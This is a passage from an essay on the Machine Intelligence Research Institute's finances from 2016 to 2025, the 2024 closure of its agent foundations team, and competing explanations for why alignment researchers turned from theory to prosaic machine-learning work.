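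In April 2020 MIRI announced its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy reports that the grant was $7,703,750 and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The grant covered two years, and $1.46 million of it came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX (MIRI, 2020). With the second half of the 2019 grant, this gave MIRI $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, almost nine times the 2016 grant and about 60% of MIRI's expected budget.

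These grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend them on any of its research. Its largest programme between 2017 and 2020 was the 2017 research directions, and much of the money presumably went to it. Funding for agent foundations probably grew much less than MIRI's income did.

MIRI stopped treating that programme as its main work eight months after announcing the grant. During 2020 it had also received $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and about $1.1 million from other donors. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, partly because this support was strong and partly because it wanted firmer plans to show donors.

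MIRI then received a windfall in 2021, when its revenue was $25.6 million and its expenses were $6.8 million, according to Intellispect, a website that summarises American charities' tax filings. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)* attributes part of the revenue to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who donated several million dollars' worth of its currency. Revenue fell to $1.9 million the following year, according to Intellispect.

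After that, MIRI funded itself largely from savings. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows income of $1.53 million and expenses of $6.51 million for 2024. MIRI ended that year with net assets of $15,242,215, which Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2026) checked against the tax filing.

| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves | Research decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
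| 2016 | $0.5 million from Open Philanthropy | – | – | Adds a machine-learning agenda |
| 2017 | $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy, over three years | – | – | Starts the 2017 research directions |
| 2018 | – | – | – | Stops publishing most results |
| 2019 | $2.65 million from Open Philanthropy, over two years | $5.4–7.7 million | – | Expands the research team |
| 2020 | About $6.4 million | $7.7 million | – | Gives up the 2017 research directions as its main work |
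| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million | – | Keeps the agent foundations team the same size |
| 2022 | $1.9 million | $5.3 million | – | Starts a small theory team under Soares |
| 2023 | – | $5.4–7.7 million | – | Begins moving into communications and governance |
| 2024 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million | Closes the agent foundations team |
| 2025 | Seeks $6 million | About $7.1 million | $10 million before new donations | Keeps a small amount of technical alignment research |

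For 2016 to 2019 the table lists only Open Philanthropy's new grants, so MIRI's full income in those years was higher.

### Could MIRI have afforded its theorists?

MIRI did not close the agent foundations team for lack of money, since it still had more than two years' spending in reserve at the end of 2024. The best test of whether funding was holding the theorists back is 2021, when MIRI took in almost four times what it spent. It could have hired more theorists then, but it kept the team as it was.

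MIRI's savings also came partly from doing less research. In its end-of-year post for 2024, MIRI said it had not needed a fundraiser since 2019, both because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and because it had scaled back its plans for alignment research. It began scaling back in late 2020, before most of that support arrived.

Money may still have mattered a little in 2024. MIRI tries to keep two years' spending in reserve and was hiring for its communications and governance teams. It did not know whether donors who had supported its research would also pay for policy work, so each theorist's salary used up savings that the new teams might need. But MIRI decided against sponsoring the theorists as an independent group that would raise its own funds. Sponsorship would presumably have cost very little, so saving money was probably not the main reason.

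The accounts therefore support the official explanation that the leaders had lost hope, but they cannot show whether the leaders had lost hope in the theory itself or only in finishing it before advanced AI arrived. Some of this despair may have begun years earlier. In an interview, Yudkowsky said "I did my crying in 2015". A listener took him to mean that he had realised then, presumably after the founding of OpenAI, that superintelligence would arrive before anyone solved alignment. If this is right, his despair could hardly have been a response to the agent foundations agenda's results, because the agenda was only about a year old and logical induction did not yet exist.

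### What researchers said about leaving

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote several agent foundations papers before turning to prosaic alignment, is the clearest case of a theorist who changed his mind about what to work on. *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's 2026 essay on the alignment field's recent history, treats Christiano's writings as the main intellectual case for the change. Christiano had lost confidence that a theory of agents was necessary, which is different from thinking the theory had failed, and he did not argue that MIRI's theorems were wrong.

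Abram Demski left MIRI because it "eliminated" his team, according to his post *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He still believed in agent foundations. The closure slowed his research before it took effect, because he spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to it, and later on applications for grants and jobs. When he wrote the post, he had no funding and had opened a Patreon account, where supporters could pledge a monthly sum. He preferred taking money from people who already valued his work to regularly justifying it in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level he then offered to earn a year's salary.

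Thomas Kwa was much more critical of the research. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a written dialogue on LessWrong, he describes a small team that worked under Soares from September 2022. The team's subject was close to agent foundations, but it was separate from Garrabrant's agent foundations team and started well after MIRI had given up on the 2017 research directions. Its members first tried to describe Soares's "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities outrun its alignment, and later tried to understand ideal goal-directed thinking in general. Kwa says they usually looked at a problem for a few days or months, found it intractable or not really what they wanted, and abandoned it.

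Kwa blamed this partly on how the team worked. Its members had little research experience, and they saw Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of six. Kwa found him hard to disagree with because he became visibly distressed when he thought someone was on the wrong track. Soares also kept most of his ideas from the team because he feared the ideas could help people build more capable AI.

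The team could share their own ideas but needed Soares's permission to share anything he had told them. Because the project was meant to teach them to think as he did, they could rarely tell which ideas were their own, and Kwa said that this discouraged them from sharing anything. Another researcher eventually pointed out many problems with the project, and Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. MIRI had expected to lose this kind of criticism when it adopted its nondisclosure policy in 2018.

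Kwa also came to doubt the approach itself. He thought agent foundations was progressing too slowly, and guessed that theory did not need to get ahead of what people know about machine learning. He compared the field with biology in the 1940s and 1950s. John von Neumann worked out by reasoning alone that hereditary information must be digital, because organisms have to correct copying errors, but he got no further. Biologists needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA. Kwa qualified the comparison after a reader criticised it.

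Kwa cut his time on the project to a quarter in March 2023, when he realised how few concrete problems it was producing. By that autumn he wanted to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and on control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is not aligned. He thought both fields had recently produced a great deal of very good work. His reasons were working conditions, doubts about the theory and the appeal of faster progress elsewhere, and he did not include money among them.

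His colleagues mostly agreed that the project had failed, but they drew different conclusions. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He had tried to design a simple agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. Peter Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence, because it would have to model its own future planning. This led Gillen back to the agenda's old problem of how an agent can trust its later self. He came to respect logical induction and MIRI's work on trust in successors more.

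Barnett was disappointed with the lack of progress and wondered whether the technical problem was so hard that people should concentrate on communication and politics instead. Barnett later helped start MIRI's work on AI governance. Vivek Hebbar was still fairly excited about an idea he had started on that June, and Gillen was still writing about theory in 2026. All three had worked on the same unsuccessful project, and what they did afterward depended more on whether they expected the next attempt to go better than on the project's failure.

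None of this shows that agent foundations was in crisis before the prosaic turn. Kwa joined MIRI two months before ChatGPT appeared and formed his judgment during the following year, when work on language models was expanding quickly. He acknowledged that by then the whole field had more concrete research directions than ever before.

Simply counting the people who left MIRI would also be misleading. Some staff left in 2020 because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them, but they had been working on the 2017 research directions. Evan Hubinger's biggest project at MIRI that year was a survey of eleven proposals for prosaic alignment. He was already studying machine-learning systems there, so his later move to Anthropic was not a switch from agent foundations to machine learning.

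### Money for theory since 2024

After the closure, funding became a much more serious problem. Several former MIRI theorists applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund through a new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which received only relatively small grants. One of the people involved said the field still lacked an institutional home and its researchers would probably have to apply for funding separately. The same fund later offered MIRI $1.6 million for its 2025 fundraiser, on condition that other donors matched it. By then MIRI was working mainly on publicity and policy.

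Some theorists could still find work despite the small grants, as Demski did with a research post at AFFINE by 2026. But because grants were small, a group that had shared an employer now spent time looking for money and designing an organisation. This could slow down research even if everyone still believed in it.

Theorists also had reason to worry about the largest donor in AI safety. In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and would not normally take on new ones. Open Philanthropy would apply a higher standard to grants that needed Good Ventures' limited attention. People who knew about the cuts named wild-animal welfare and research into whether digital minds deserve moral consideration among the areas affected, but did not name agent foundations.

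Moskovitz explained that grants took his time and energy as well as his money, because he had to understand them and defend them to other people. He had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to rely entirely on Open Philanthropy's judgment. He thought the rationality community, whose main website is LessWrong, should look for donors who shared its outlook. Many agent foundations researchers publish on LessWrong, so they could reasonably expect to be affected.

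A grantee argued that the policy was shortsighted because work on strange and neglected questions, including MIRI's research and decision theory, had attracted donors such as Tallinn and Buterin to the field. Buterin's gift to MIRI fits this argument. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider some of the excluded work again, including research on digital minds.

Good Ventures' announcement came at about the same time as the closure of MIRI's team but does not explain it. MIRI had enough money to keep the team, and its leaders had been losing hope for years. Good Ventures' policy may have made it harder for the theorists to find new donors after the closure.

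### Did newcomers choose the easier problems?

Most of today's prosaic alignment researchers never worked on agent foundations, so no MIRI decision could have driven them out. In a December 2024 postmortem of the alignment field, John Wentworth tried to explain what they chose instead. He compared most of them to a man who drops his keys in the dark but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. According to Wentworth, ideas spread through the field when they gave people problems they could solve, whether or not solving them would help anyone survive superintelligence. He had hoped that alignment would develop a proper paradigm and then progress much faster, but he now considered that hope more or less dead. He proposed recruiting people with doctoral-level technical skills, especially physicists, because he thought they were better prepared for problems that nobody yet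 knew how to approach.

Kwa's experience supports part of this. He had talked to dozens of researchers at a major machine-learning conference, and thought the average author there would abandon an opaque problem for something that produced a paper. He did not think this was foolish, because sometimes a problem is too hard and nobody knows which simplifying assumptions would make it manageable. He also suggested that people who work on easier problems may honestly believe alignment is easier.

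The streetlight comparison assumes that the most important problems are not the ones researchers can easily study. Someone who expects advanced AI to resemble language models could answer that those problems are in the systems researchers can already study. Wentworth's account also leaves out the possibility that working on a tractable problem is the best way to approach a harder one. Kwa read Kuhn as saying that paradigms catch on because they solve problems for people who began with different approaches. He advised researchers to solve the problems they thought important, then try to solve other people's, and not worry about whether their field was preparadigmatic.

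Vanessa Kosoy agreed with much of the postmortem but thought it had left out MIRI's role. MIRI had made agent foundations well known, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that all such approaches were hopeless. She added that MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged people because, if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed whatever they did, so they might as well assume it was wrong. She also thought that MIRI was poorly organised and had engaged too little with earlier research, partly out of hubris. MIRI had never pressured her to keep quiet, but she had felt uncomfortable saying such things while it paid her.

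Some people in online discussions have reasoned as she described. One writer argued that MIRI had plenty of money and still judged technical safety research not worth funding, and that its experience should count in any discussion of less popular approaches. Another replied that this judgment applied at most to the research MIRI had sponsored. The second writer shared MIRI's low expectations for that research but was optimistic about work on natural abstractions and incomplete preferences.

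Kosoy's explanation cannot account for the start of the prosaic turn in 2016, when MIRI was announcing a breakthrough. MIRI first admitted a major failure in 2020, and it was a failure of the 2017 research directions. If that admission discredited agent foundations, it was partly because people confused agent foundations with those directions. Her explanation is more convincing for the years after 2021, when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that alignment in general was hopeless and then stopped sponsoring the theorists.

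### Grants, laboratories and prestige

Ngo, who had criticised "realism about rationality" in 2018, gives funders and companies a much larger role. In the first of his 2026 essays on the field's history, he writes that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and, at about the same time, gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley ten times as much. In 2017, by Ngo's figures, MIRI received $3.75 million, less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety, while university groups received almost $10 million and OpenAI received $30 million. The OpenAI grant also gave Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board.

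Ngo concludes that Open Philanthropy allocated money largely by conventional prestige, and that its choices shaped what people came to think of as alignment research. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two of its advisors at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Prestige is not the only explanation for the striking contrast in funding. Open Philanthropy's advisors and Daniel Dewey had their own reasons to doubt that MIRI's agenda would help with real systems. But Ngo can fairly reply that Dewey also counted the lack of support among AI researchers against MIRI, when most of those researchers did not yet take the danger from AI seriously.

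It is also unclear what MIRI would have done with more money. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a long-standing critic recalled that MIRI had once planned to build a safe AI with a small team, and thought that extra money in 2016 would have supported such a plan. Others doubted that MIRI still intended this by then. When its grants increased, MIRI put most of its effort into the engineering-heavy programme of 2017. In 2021 it had far more money than it needed and did not enlarge the agent foundations team. These later choices do not settle whether earlier funding could have produced a larger field, because a larger grant in 2016 would have reached MIRI while its theorists were reporting their best results.

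The second essay, *What just happened?*, turns to the laboratories. Ngo describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards more practical and empirical alignment research, which he says began around the time OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy entered the field. He argues that people increasingly justified alignment research by its expected consequences, and that such arguments are easy to bend towards whatever a researcher already wants to do. He thinks many people wanted to pull some important lever, and that the big levers tended to come with money, prestige and access to power.

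His main example is training from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's comparisons of its behavior. An early version taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and others developed the method as alignment research, but it also made language models much more useful. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI researchers also worked on a web-browsing model, partly because they hoped it would be more honest. According to Ngo, that model was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

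If he is right, a newcomer to prosaic alignment could help build a successful product and regard the same work as safety research, an option agent foundations did not offer. Christiano disputes part of this history and thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers that people preferred even a small model trained with feedback to a large one trained on examples.

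This dispute is about how much alignment researchers sped up AI, and settling it might not explain why newcomers avoided theory. Many may have joined the labs because they thought the labs had been right about where AI was heading. A reader of Ngo's first essay wrote that events had vindicated Amodei's and Christiano's outlook more than anyone else's predictions. Ngo agrees that the prediction of prosaic AI has held up well, but he objects to the idea that understanding intelligence is therefore unnecessary. He now works on agent foundations because people might build an AI without understanding intelligence and still need that understanding to align it.

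Ngo's change of direction is slight evidence against a purely financial explanation. For his first five years in AI safety, he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations, and he worked at DeepMind and later OpenAI. He took up the theory only around 2024, when the main employer of agent-foundations researchers was closing its team. He admits that he may be arguing for his own field.

Others who know the theory well are less enthusiastic about its uses. One early contributor, whom the paper on cooperating programs credits with its main result, commented that agent foundations has little to do with aligning the AI people are building now. This contributor considers it an "extremely fun field" of mathematics and philosophy, and prefers not to oversell it. Another reader raised much the same objection as Ngo had in 2018. Defenders replied that few people had seriously tried to find an exact theory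 of intelligence, and that physics looked just as unpromising before Newton.

Better figures might show when newcomers began to avoid theory, but MIRI's secrecy makes paper counts unreliable. Longterm Wiki reports almost no new publications from MIRI's core researchers between 2018 and 2022, although Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy published substantial work in those years.

Matching dates also can't show what caused the shift. OpenAI received its $30 million in 2017, just as prosaic alignment was becoming established, but the successes of deep learning could have persuaded funders and researchers independently. MIRI's own accounts show that it received its largest grant in April 2020 and gave up its largest research programme that December, yet nobody suggests that the grant was the reason. Measuring the influence of money on newcomers would require knowing what they would have worked on if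 theory had paid equally well. Ngo's and Wentworth's accounts rest mainly on their own observations of the field, and neither includes such a comparison.
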